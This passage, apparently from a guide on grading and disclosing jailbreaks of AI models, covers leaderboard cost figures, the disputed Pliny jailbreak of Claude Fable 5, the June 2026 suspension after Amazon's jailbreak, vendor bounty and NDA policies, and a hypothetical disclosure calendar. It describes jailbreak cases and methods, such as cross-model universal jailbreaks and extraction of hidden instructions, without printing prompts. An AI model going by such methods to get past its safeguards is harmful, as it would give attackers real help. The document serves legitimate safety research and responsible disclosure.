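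| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between the models is too large for any plausible grading error to explain, but the exact dollar figures are less reliable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that they are the cost to an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, not the market price of a jailbreak. They also assume an attacker with little skill. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones, so an expert would probably spend much less than $58.

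For the two strongest models, $14,000 is a lower bound. Even after a thousand failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The tests also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which are often more powerful. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he had little reason to discredit its leaderboard.

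A single price can also hide differences between subjects. Finding a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 cost only $24. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological requests, while experts had found 10 on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. It did no better than Grok 4.3 in any other area. A biosecurity official and a bank could reasonably disagree about whether the newer model was safer.

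The definition of "universal" also matters. In the running case, the researchers agreed to stop testing if one jailbreak worked on more than half of the requests in every harm area. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of the requests in each area would meet that rule but not FAR.AI's standard, which a jailbreak could meet by working on 80% of the fraud requests and nothing else. Anyone who calls a jailbreak universal should give the threshold in the same sentence.

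FAR.AI's measure has an important advantage over a severity scale because nobody has to judge how much an answer would help a terrorist, only whether the model gave real help. But a low price alone does not make a model dangerous, because a model that knows very little about weapons could be cheap to jailbreak and still useless to an attacker.

### Compared with what?

Capability gain depends on what the assessor assumes an attacker already has. This mattered in practice in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the model's brief suspension. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested,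 even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Compared with what those models could already do, the jailbreak gave attackers little or nothing new.

This is a reasonable way to estimate the extra danger from one jailbreak, because a criminal who can get the same code from Haiku does not need to jailbreak Fable 5. However, Anthropic chose the comparison, ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result.

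Using other AI models as the baseline can also understate the danger. If one vendor releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, every other vendor can say that jailbreaks of its own model add nothing, because an attacker could use the poorly safeguarded one. That model's vendor can then say the same about the next model with weak safeguards. Each jailbreak might get a low score even though together they pose a serious danger to the public. This worry is more than theoretical, because FAR.AI found that two of the four leading models were very cheap to jailbreak.

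It is probably best to report capability gain against two baselines. The first would include everything an attacker can get, including poorly protected models, and help a vendor decide how urgently to act. The second would leave out help that other models give only after a jailbreak, and show how much the safeguards as a whole are supposed to prevent. Both need a date and a list of the tools compared. In the running case, the gain on the cyber requests is zero against both baselines, because ordinary software already provides the same help without a jailbreak.

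### When publication changes the score

Anthropic's draft scores public jailbreaks higher for discoverability than confidential ones, so a researcher can raise a jailbreak's severity score just by publishing it.

Giving a published jailbreak a higher severity score makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because more people can use it. But this could encourage careless publication, since a jailbreak reported privately gets a lower score and perhaps a slower response from the vendor. Vendors can avoid this by basing their response time on the score the jailbreak would have if it became public.

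A confidential jailbreak may still be easy to discover. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the building blocks for some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a web search. If one trusted researcher reports such a jailbreak and says nothing in public, a strict reading of the draft would give it zero for discoverability. But the draft also gives the full score to a jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public. The second rule seems much safer here, since the researcher's silence does not stop anyone else from finding the jailbreak.

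### The dispute over Pliny's jailbreak

Soon after Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past its safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he posted answers on cybersecurity and chemistry, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions.

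Anthropic rejected the claim. It told the news site SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. It said that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted answers, and that others contained general information that was already public. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic denied Pliny had bypassed the model's safety classifiers.

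The two sides were arguing about several things at once. One was which model wrote an answer, a question of fact that Anthropic should be able to settle from its records. An outsider can find it surprisingly hard to tell. Under the safeguards Anthropic described at the end of June, a request that Fable 5's classifiers block goes to Opus 4.8 instead. The user gets a notice, but a tester running hundreds of automated prompts could easily miss it and credit the answer to the wrong model. The program in the running case therefore has to save the name of the model that produced each answer.

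Experts would need to see the full answers to judge whether they gave meaningful help. Screenshots on social media are poor evidence because the dangerous parts are either missing or available to everyone. Whether Pliny had "jailbroken" the model depends partly on how the word is defined. Getting a model to say something its refusal training should have prevented is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if a separate classifier would have blocked anything worse.

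Anthropic did not use the word "jailbreak" consistently. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help, but its 30 June post included a category for minor jailbreaks, which unlock only things that are very unlikely to be harmful. It wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were in that category. By the second definition, Pliny could have had a real but minor jailbreak.

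The public evidence does not show whether Pliny or Anthropic was right about the answers. Government testers, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That makes a broad failure less likely, but it does not refute a claim about particular outputs. Pliny could have made a stronger case by giving the full conversations to an independent expert, and Anthropic could have let the same expert check its records.

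### Who should do the grading

Most disputes get less attention than Pliny's, and the vendor decides them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that vendors often use unpublished criteria, which differ so much that one company's most severe finding might barely interest another. Vendors also have a reason to give low grades, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks. Gleave reports that, in FAR.AI's experience, vendors listen to findings but contest their severity.

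The CJS rule against lowering a level stops a vendor from calculating a high level and then reducing it. But the vendor can still score capability gain as zero at the start, which ends the process before anyone considers the other axes. That first score therefore needs the most outside scrutiny.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The vendor could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. This seems a sensible compromise because the vendor would keep control over its response but would be embarrassed to overrule experts often.

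Resilient Cyber would go further and have an outside body maintain the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success. The argument is still good, because a company that writes the scale can make its own failures look minor while applying every rule correctly.

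Unlike outsiders, vendors can see which safeguards a jailbreak got past and whether other customers are using the same method. A fair severity grade therefore needs the vendor's records as well as an outsider's judgement.

In the running case, the outside security researcher scores the cyber findings before seeing the team's scores. Both give zero for capability gain, but the researcher objects to the team's draft title, which calls the results "critical". The team meant that the safeguards failed often, but readers would think it had found something dangerous. The team changes the title and attaches the list of tools it used as a baseline to each vendor's draft report.

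## Reporting a jailbreak to the vendor

The person who opens a jailbreak report has usually never heard of the researchers and has a long queue of other messages. The company may already have decided that jailbreaks do not count as security flaws. A good report lets the reader confirm the problem quickly and see why it matters.

### What to put in the report

Knowing why vendors reject reports can help researchers write better ones. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that excluded AI flaws without a demonstrable impact, seven that excluded behaviour they considered normal for the model, and five that excluded flaws nobody could reproduce reliably.

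Reproducing a jailbreak can take many tries. If it works on 3% of attempts, a vendor employee who tries it five times has about an 86% chance of never seeing it work. The report should therefore include the success rate, the number of attempts, and how many tries the vendor should allow. It should also include the exact model name, the date and time of each success, and whether the researchers used the chat app or sent prompts from a program, because the two may have different safeguards.

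Redacted examples and a severity estimate show the impact of the jailbreak. Quoting the vendor's usage policy helps answer the objection that the model is behaving as intended. For example, if the policy forbids help with scams, the vendor would struggle to claim that it meant the model to write one.

Without that link, even a careful report can fail. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants, reproduces a rejection from GitHub, which found no security risk because the attack did not bypass any control on its own platform. That flaw was not a jailbreak, but a vendor could easily dismiss a jailbreak report in the same way.

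The report should also explain that a search tool found the jailbreaks and give the planned publication date. Coordinated disclosure normally includes a date in the first message, and if researchers first send it after two months of silence, it looks like a threat.

### Sending it safely

Researchers should leave the jailbreak out of their first message. They can describe the problem in general terms, ask for a named contact, and send the prompts once they know who will read them. They should get the address from the vendor's own website, where many companies list their security contact in a standard file called security.txt. If the vendor has no secure reporting portal, the researchers can encrypt the file containing the prompts and give the password by phone. They should save a dated copy of everything they send, because they may later have to show that they tried to report the problem.

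Using a chatbot to draft the report creates another risk. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, asked a security mailing list whether confidential flaws could leak when chatbot operators train new models on users' prompts. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a reply to Stanley, Dahlman (2026) thought training took too long for this to be the main worry during a short embargo, but advised assuming that anyone who receives information might leak it. For a jailbreak report, the more immediate problem is that pasting the prompts into another company's chatbot gives them to that company.

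### How many vendors accept reports

Piao and colleagues did the broadest study of which AI vendors accept reports, covering 264 companies. They took the companies from nine AI categories in the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, then looked for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches.

The study found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, for 96 of the 264 companies (36%). It may have missed a few, but a researcher with a jailbreak to report would probably have missed them too. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, and another 16% had a formal policy but paid nothing. Most of the rest offered only a contact address.

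Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, only 3 accepted reports of them. With so few vendors, one policy change would move the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. It is still fairly clear that vendors tend to refuse jailbreak reports, because those that mentioned jailbreaks had at least thought about them, and most refused.

The study sorts vendors into three profiles:

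- Proactive vendors (46) explain which AI flaws they accept, or at least offer another place to send them.
- Silent vendors (115) accept security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103) reject AI reports or have no reporting channel.

The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading, since only seven of those 103 vendors had decided to turn AI reports away. The other 96 had no reporting channel, and a small start-up among them might respond well to a polite email to its founder. It is also hard to tell how a vendor will respond if its policy does not mention AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had fixed AI flaws that its policy did not cover. A proactive vendor may still refuse jailbreak reports, as Google did despite being in the most supportive group.

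Companies that develop their own models did better than average. About half of them covered AI in their policies, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% committed the vendor to a response timeline, compared with 31% of other policies.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on the press, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy incidents. Even so, the gap is large, and two of the running case's three harm areas, fraud and harassment, involve harmful content rather than broken security.

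### Where to report at the largest vendors

The study covers policies only up to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened new programmes. The table gives the main routes for reporting a jailbreak in 2026. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August.

| Vendor and subject | Route | Reward | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty, with applications open all year | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | Participants must be accepted and sign an NDA |
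| OpenAI, other subjects | Content report form, or occasional private campaigns | The public safety bounty makes only case-by-case exceptions | Jailbreaks are normally out of scope |
| Anthropic, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted researchers | Yes | The NDA covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme on HackerOne | None | Covers only Fable 5 |
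| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | None | No way to describe the method |
| Meta | No dedicated route | None | Vulnerability programmes exclude jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | None | No sign that anyone replies |

OpenAI's biology bounty ran for limited periods until July, when OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the top reward. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), which set the rules for the previous round, required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions in a new chat without setting off the moderation system. A conventional security flaw can still earn much more, up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

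For other subjects, OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. Few jailbreaks have a specific fix, so a team studying fraud should not count on a reward.

Anthropic's open programme is unlikely to help such a team either, because the company says its cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams. A researcher who gets Fable 5 to write a convincing scam email would have to use the general email address. In announcing these programmes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised a reply by a particular date.

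There is less evidence about Chinese vendors, but some of it is encouraging. For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), researchers reported to six platforms that users could extract applications' hidden instructions. All six acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu went further, rating the flaws as medium severity and giving the researchers some recognition under their bug bounty programs. But the two companies might treat a jailbreak report differently, because jailbreaks don't fit ordinary security categories as well as leaked instructions do.

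### Google's case for in-product reports

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because they need long-term work and affect only the user's own session. In the policy Piao and colleagues studied, Google also said that fully preventing them may be impossible. It prefers users to report bad answers through the product itself.

An in-product report takes seconds to file, anyone can file one, and thousands of them could reveal a common problem that no single researcher would notice.

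Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's system and found it unsuitable for reporting serious jailbreaks. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google did not acknowledge the report or offer any way to track it. The alternative was a form for content illegal in the user's country, where Google warns that it may take no action. Both options are for reporting a particular answer, so researchers have nowhere to explain that one method produces hundreds of unsafe answers.

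Google can handle detailed reports when it considers them in scope. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports that Google told the researchers it had filed a bug with the responsible team and would let them know the outcome. Jailbreaks are hard to fix, which is a good reason not to promise a quick repair, but it does not explain why a researcher with a universal jailbreak cannot get the same reply.

### The argument over NDAs

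Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the NDAs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties are far too broad. Participants in Anthropic's programme need Anthropic's consent to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside it, and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings and communications. Neither NDA clearly lets participants warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The public may never learn how serious a flaw was or how long the vendor took to fix it. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it.

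Vendors have a good reason to want some secrecy, because early publication helps attackers. A published biology jailbreak could give someone dangerous help in the weeks before the vendor blocks it. Anthropic's severity scale accordingly rates public techniques as more severe than confidential ones. Publication can remain dangerous after a fix, because close variants of the jailbreak may still work.

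A recent allegation supports arguments both for and against keeping resolved jailbreaks confidential. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's claim that the same prompts still worked on Claude after Anthropic marked the jailbreak "resolved", and that the company did not answer his emails. If he is right, publishing those prompts after the supposed fix would have given attackers a working jailbreak. But an NDA covering resolved flaws would have stopped him from revealing that the fix had failed.

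Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and to inform governments and other affected vendors at any time. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping the prompts secret, but it is a weak argument against the rest of the proposal, because attackers already assume that models can be jailbroken and learn little from hearing that someone succeeded.

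Anthropic's cyber programme accepts jailbreak reports without an NDA. Anyone can submit a finding, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on the company after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, rather than to a difference in risk severity.

Pressure probably did matter, but there is also a reasonable case for treating biology more strictly. Defenders can often repair a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals, while there may be no quick defence against a new pathogen. This could justify a longer embargo in biology and tighter control of the prompts, but not permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works.

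Researchers must also choose between being paid and being free to publish, since the open cyber programme pays nothing. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. Paying for reports in the open programme would reduce that temptation without requiring an NDA.

A researcher who has found a jailbreak independently should read the bounty programme's terms before submitting it. The submission could bring the discovery under the programme's NDA, and the researcher might then lose the right to publish a nearly finished paper.

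### What happened to people who reported

Published accounts of jailbreak reports are short and mostly discouraging. The most detailed recent one is in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (September 2026). The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. They found no other way to report a jailbreak, so they emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. They also contacted OpenAI through its content report form, and OpenAI thanked them and passed the findings to the teams responsible.

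Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to rely on personal contacts to get attention for their findings. This is a poor way to prioritize reports, because a stranger may have found something more dangerous than a friend has. Contacts do not guarantee action either, since even the vendors that work with FAR.AI decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act on any particular finding.

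Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI got no real answer, even though he sent it to the address that xAI's bounty page lists for problems with its models. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage vendors from answering, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also explain the silence, and there is no evidence about which explanation applies to xAI.

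A vendor's failure to respond can mean less than it seems to. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) states that none of five vendors had responded to reports sent in October, but the paper came out that same month, and a few weeks is not long for a company to investigate.

Vague disclosure statements make it hard to judge how well vendors respond. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports disclosing its findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January, and describes the process as "ongoing" at the time of submission. That could mean regular contact with the vendors or messages that none of them had answered.

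Reports through an established go-between have had better results. In a 2025 CERT/CC note on two jailbreaks that affected several vendors, Cullen reported that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks. One of the two, Inception, has the same name as the jailbreak in the recent allegation against Anthropic, so at least one of those changes may not have lasted.

These accounts can't provide a reliable response rate because researchers whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write about them. Vendors have the full records but rarely publish them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI's bounty accepts or why. Its author thinks the modest payouts most likely mean the systems are already fairly robust, but cannot rule out that OpenAI is grading reports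 harshly to save money.

### How long to wait before publishing

Ninety days is a common embargo in software security and a reasonable starting point for jailbreaks. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI's effect on vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time from report to release for fixed flaws was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors seem to use most of the time they get, so there is good reason to set a deadline.

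The vendor of a hosted model can sometimes work much faster. On 1 July, about three weeks after Fable 5 launched, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model had a classifier against the jailbreak that had led to its suspension. Few reports will get that much attention, though, so most fixes will probably take longer.

Someone else may find the same jailbreak during the embargo. If the chance of this is 10% a month, it reaches about 27% over three months, and if it is 30% a month, about 66%. Nobody knows the true monthly figure for a particular jailbreak, but researchers can roughly estimate it from how much time and money they spent finding the jailbreak themselves.

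People who maintain open-source software disagree about whether AI has made embargoes pointless. In the mailing list discussion, Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with an LLM. Coopersmith wrote in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of major internet name servers seemed to share that view. Dahlman replied to Stanley that it depends on how much effort it took to find the flaw. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is much easier to rediscover than one that takes tens of thousands of dollars of computing. *SoK* found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened, which suggests that embargoes on ordinary software still have some value.

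When a flaw in ordinary software is easy to rediscover, that is a reason for a shorter embargo, because users who hear about the flaw can protect themselves. The likely victims of a jailbreak mostly can't protect themselves, and publishing the method after a month would give it to every attacker, including those who would never have found it. If a jailbreak is easy to rediscover, researchers should press the vendor for a faster fix and privately warn businesses that use the model, but they do not need to publish the prompts sooner.

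An embargo protects very little once a method is public. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* was published without an embargo because a blog post had already described an informal version of the attack, and the researchers had a defence that vendors could adopt.

The embargo terms should also cover early warnings and extensions. Researchers can reserve the right to publish a warning early if someone else releases the jailbreak or criminals start using it. They can also offer one extension to a vendor that has a partial fix and a completion date. Without a limit on extensions, a vendor could keep delaying publication for years.

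If every jailbreak that a search tool found after a fix started a new 90-day embargo, the researchers could never publish. It is better to count the 90 days from the first report and keep the newer prompts confidential for as long as necessary.

### The calendar in the running case

In the hypothetical running example, the team sends its reports in January 2027. Each vendor's report covers only that vendor's model and includes the request details, redacted examples, and the success rates before and after human checking. The maker of the open-weight model gets a report on the same day so it can improve the next version.

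| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The team sends the reports and gives 12 April, 90 days later, as the publication date |
| 14 January | Vendors A and B each name a contact; vendor C's system sends an automatic reply |
| 19 January | The team sends vendor C a reminder by the same route |
| 2 February | It emails the vendor C employee who approved the tests, and the message bounces |
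| 9 February | Vendor A introduces a new filter, and the team starts retesting |
| 12 February | The team reports new jailbreaks to vendor A |
| 26 February | It sends a registered letter to vendor C's head of security, without technical details |
| 15 March | Vendor B asks for 60 more days |
| 17 March | The team agrees to 30 days and tells everyone that publication will be on 12 May |
| 28 April | Each vendor receives the parts of the draft about its own model and has two weeks to correct errors |
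| 12 May | The team publishes |

With Vendor A's filter, the jailbreaks in the first report now succeed on only 3 of the original 90 requests. But the tool finds a new jailbreak within 40 minutes, and after two days it has new ones for 52 of the requests. Vendor A asks for another 90 days to fix them. The team refuses, since the tool would probably find more after the next fix, but promises to leave all the prompts out of the paper.

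Vendor B has a better case for an extension. It shows the team a partial fix that already works for half of its customers and expects to finish on 23 April. Sixty days would be more than it needs, so the team offers 30, which leaves time for a retest before the drafts go out.

The bounced email partly explains vendor C's silence, because the only person there who knew about the project has left. The registered letter also gets no answer. In early May, the team reruns 20 of the old jailbreaks on vendor C's model, and 17 still work. In the paper, the team lists the dates of the report, the reminders and the letter, and states that vendor C did not respond. The team does not accuse the company of ignoring the messages, because they may never have reached anyone who understood them.

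Publishing while vendor C's model is still vulnerable is defensible because the jailbroken answers would give criminals little they do not already have, and the paper contains no prompts. If the jailbreaks had produced serious help with weapons, the researchers would have gone to the authorities after a few days without a reply from the vendor.

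## Findings that affect several vendors or concern governments

A disclosure schedule meant for one vendor is harder to keep when the same jailbreak works on several vendors' models. Each vendor can fix only its own service, and if anyone publishes early, attackers learn what to try on the others. A few findings may also be serious enough to report to a government, which can respond in ways that neither the researcher nor the vendor wanted.

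### When a jailbreak works on several vendors' models

*From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a LessWrong post, describes a universal jailbreak that grew out of unrelated safety research in September 2025. Its author had written a program to produce training data for AI monitoring systems, and turned one of the program's prompts into a jailbreak in two or three hours. About three days later, the author had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models. Pliny separately developed a jailbreak based on a similar idea. If two people can find much the same weakness independently, a vendor that hears about it first shouldn't assume that its competitors' models are safe.

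Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher therefore has to contact every vendor and fill in a different form for each, with between 4 and 20 required fields. If the researcher stops after the first form, the other vendors' models remain exposed.

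Researchers should ideally tell all affected vendors on the same day. If one vendor hears a month before the others, it may fix the problem and announce the fix while the others are still vulnerable. In the 2025 CERT/CC case, X heard about a month after most of the other vendors.

Even with equal notice, vendors will rarely finish their fixes at the same time. If eight vendors each have an independent 90% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 90 days, the chance that all eight finish in time is only about 43%. The researcher will probably have to choose between publishing while a vendor is still vulnerable and making everyone wait for the slowest one. A single publication date for all vendors, with one short extension if a vendor is making real progress, seems a fair compromise.

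NDAs can make it harder to warn everyone affected. The terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties are unclear about telling a second vendor, so a researcher who reports first to the vendor with the strictest terms could lose the right to warn the others. Researchers are safer getting written permission, before submitting anything, to notify other affected vendors. Anthropic already gives this permission in its open programme for cyber jailbreaks, so other vendors would struggle to argue that it is unworkable.

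### What is left to do for an open-weight model

Reporting a jailbreak to the maker of an open-weight model can improve the next version. The LessWrong post reports tests of 23 models on 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Without step-by-step reasoning before it answered, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave fully harmful answers to 99% of the requests, compared with about 20% for the newer Kimi K3. Each test ran once and another model graded the answers, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It doesn't show that anyone's report caused the improvement, and the improvement doesn't help people who still use the older version.

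The companies that run open-weight models for customers can do more about the older versions. They can add a filter without changing the model, and they are much easier to find than everyone who has downloaded it. In the same tests, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick was almost completely vulnerable, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 jailbreak attempts with its reasoning on. These are different models, so filters may not explain the whole gap, but the author thought the lack of outside safeguards made a huge difference for open models.

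After telling the model's maker, a researcher should warn the main hosting companies and offer them a way to test their filters. The maker can help by publishing a recommended filter and telling businesses which versions are vulnerable. Nobody can protect a copy of the model on a criminal's own computer, but the jailbreak adds little there because the criminal can already retrain the model to stop refusing.

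A jailbreak found on an open-weight model may also work on hosted models, whose safeguards criminals can't remove by retraining. This is often the best reason to keep the jailbreak confidential. If it works only on the open-weight model, researchers have no final fix to wait for, and the embargo need last only until the companies hosting that model have had time to add a filter. If it also works on hosted models, the publication date should depend on when their vendors can fix it.

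### Who told whom about Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how badly disclosure can go when a finding reaches a government before anyone agrees on how serious it is. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

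Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty expert, read their report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used publicly known vulnerabilities and code with deliberately planted flaws, and had reported no new vulnerabilities in real software.

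Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

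That version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another person familiar with the company's discussions, who said instead that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding or was responding to a request. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

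The difference matters for judging Amazon, because a company that knows of a danger can hardly refuse to answer a government's question about it. In both versions, Anthropic had at most two days to deal with the jailbreak before the White House heard about it.

### The order of 12 June

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof". Another US official later said that the government had also done its own tests. Neither official described the results.

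The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports officials' claim that they spent hours asking the company to work with them. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Amodei argued in later calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

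At about 5:30 p.m., Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei had told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the order would force this suspension, and Lutnick had replied that this was the goal.

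The government had other complaints besides the jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's launch. If the government had trusted Anthropic more, the jailbreak report might have led only to a few meetings and a new filter.

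### Anthropic's tests and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point about other leading models in an open letter to the administration. Moussouris called the order an overreaction to research on work that defenders need AI to do.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while the government seems to have been more worried about what the underlying model could do if someone got further past its safeguards. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. The government's worry was reasonable, since an early bypass can be a sign of worse ones to come. But Anthropic found that the technique had not exposed any of the capabilities that made Mythos unusual, so an emergency shutdown looks hard to justify on this evidence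 alone.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and worked with the government on a new filter. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards might still not have satisfied the agencies.

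The new filter stopped nearly all uses of the reported technique but also blocked more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Ordinary programmers therefore still had more harmless requests blocked after the suspension ended. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

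A few days later, a more serious finding had a different outcome. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after first limiting it to partners vetted by the government. Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the model as OpenAI's flagship in August, so the universal jailbreaks apparently did not take it offline, even though a narrow one had taken another company's model offline. The government may have had good reasons to treat the models differently, but a researcher deciding whether to call an official could not have predicted either result.

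### Reporting to a government

Researchers still have reasons to inform governments. If a jailbreak gives serious help with weapons and the vendor doesn't respond, a government may be the only body that can make the vendor act. Governments also have experts who can assess dangerous answers that a university team could not safely keep.

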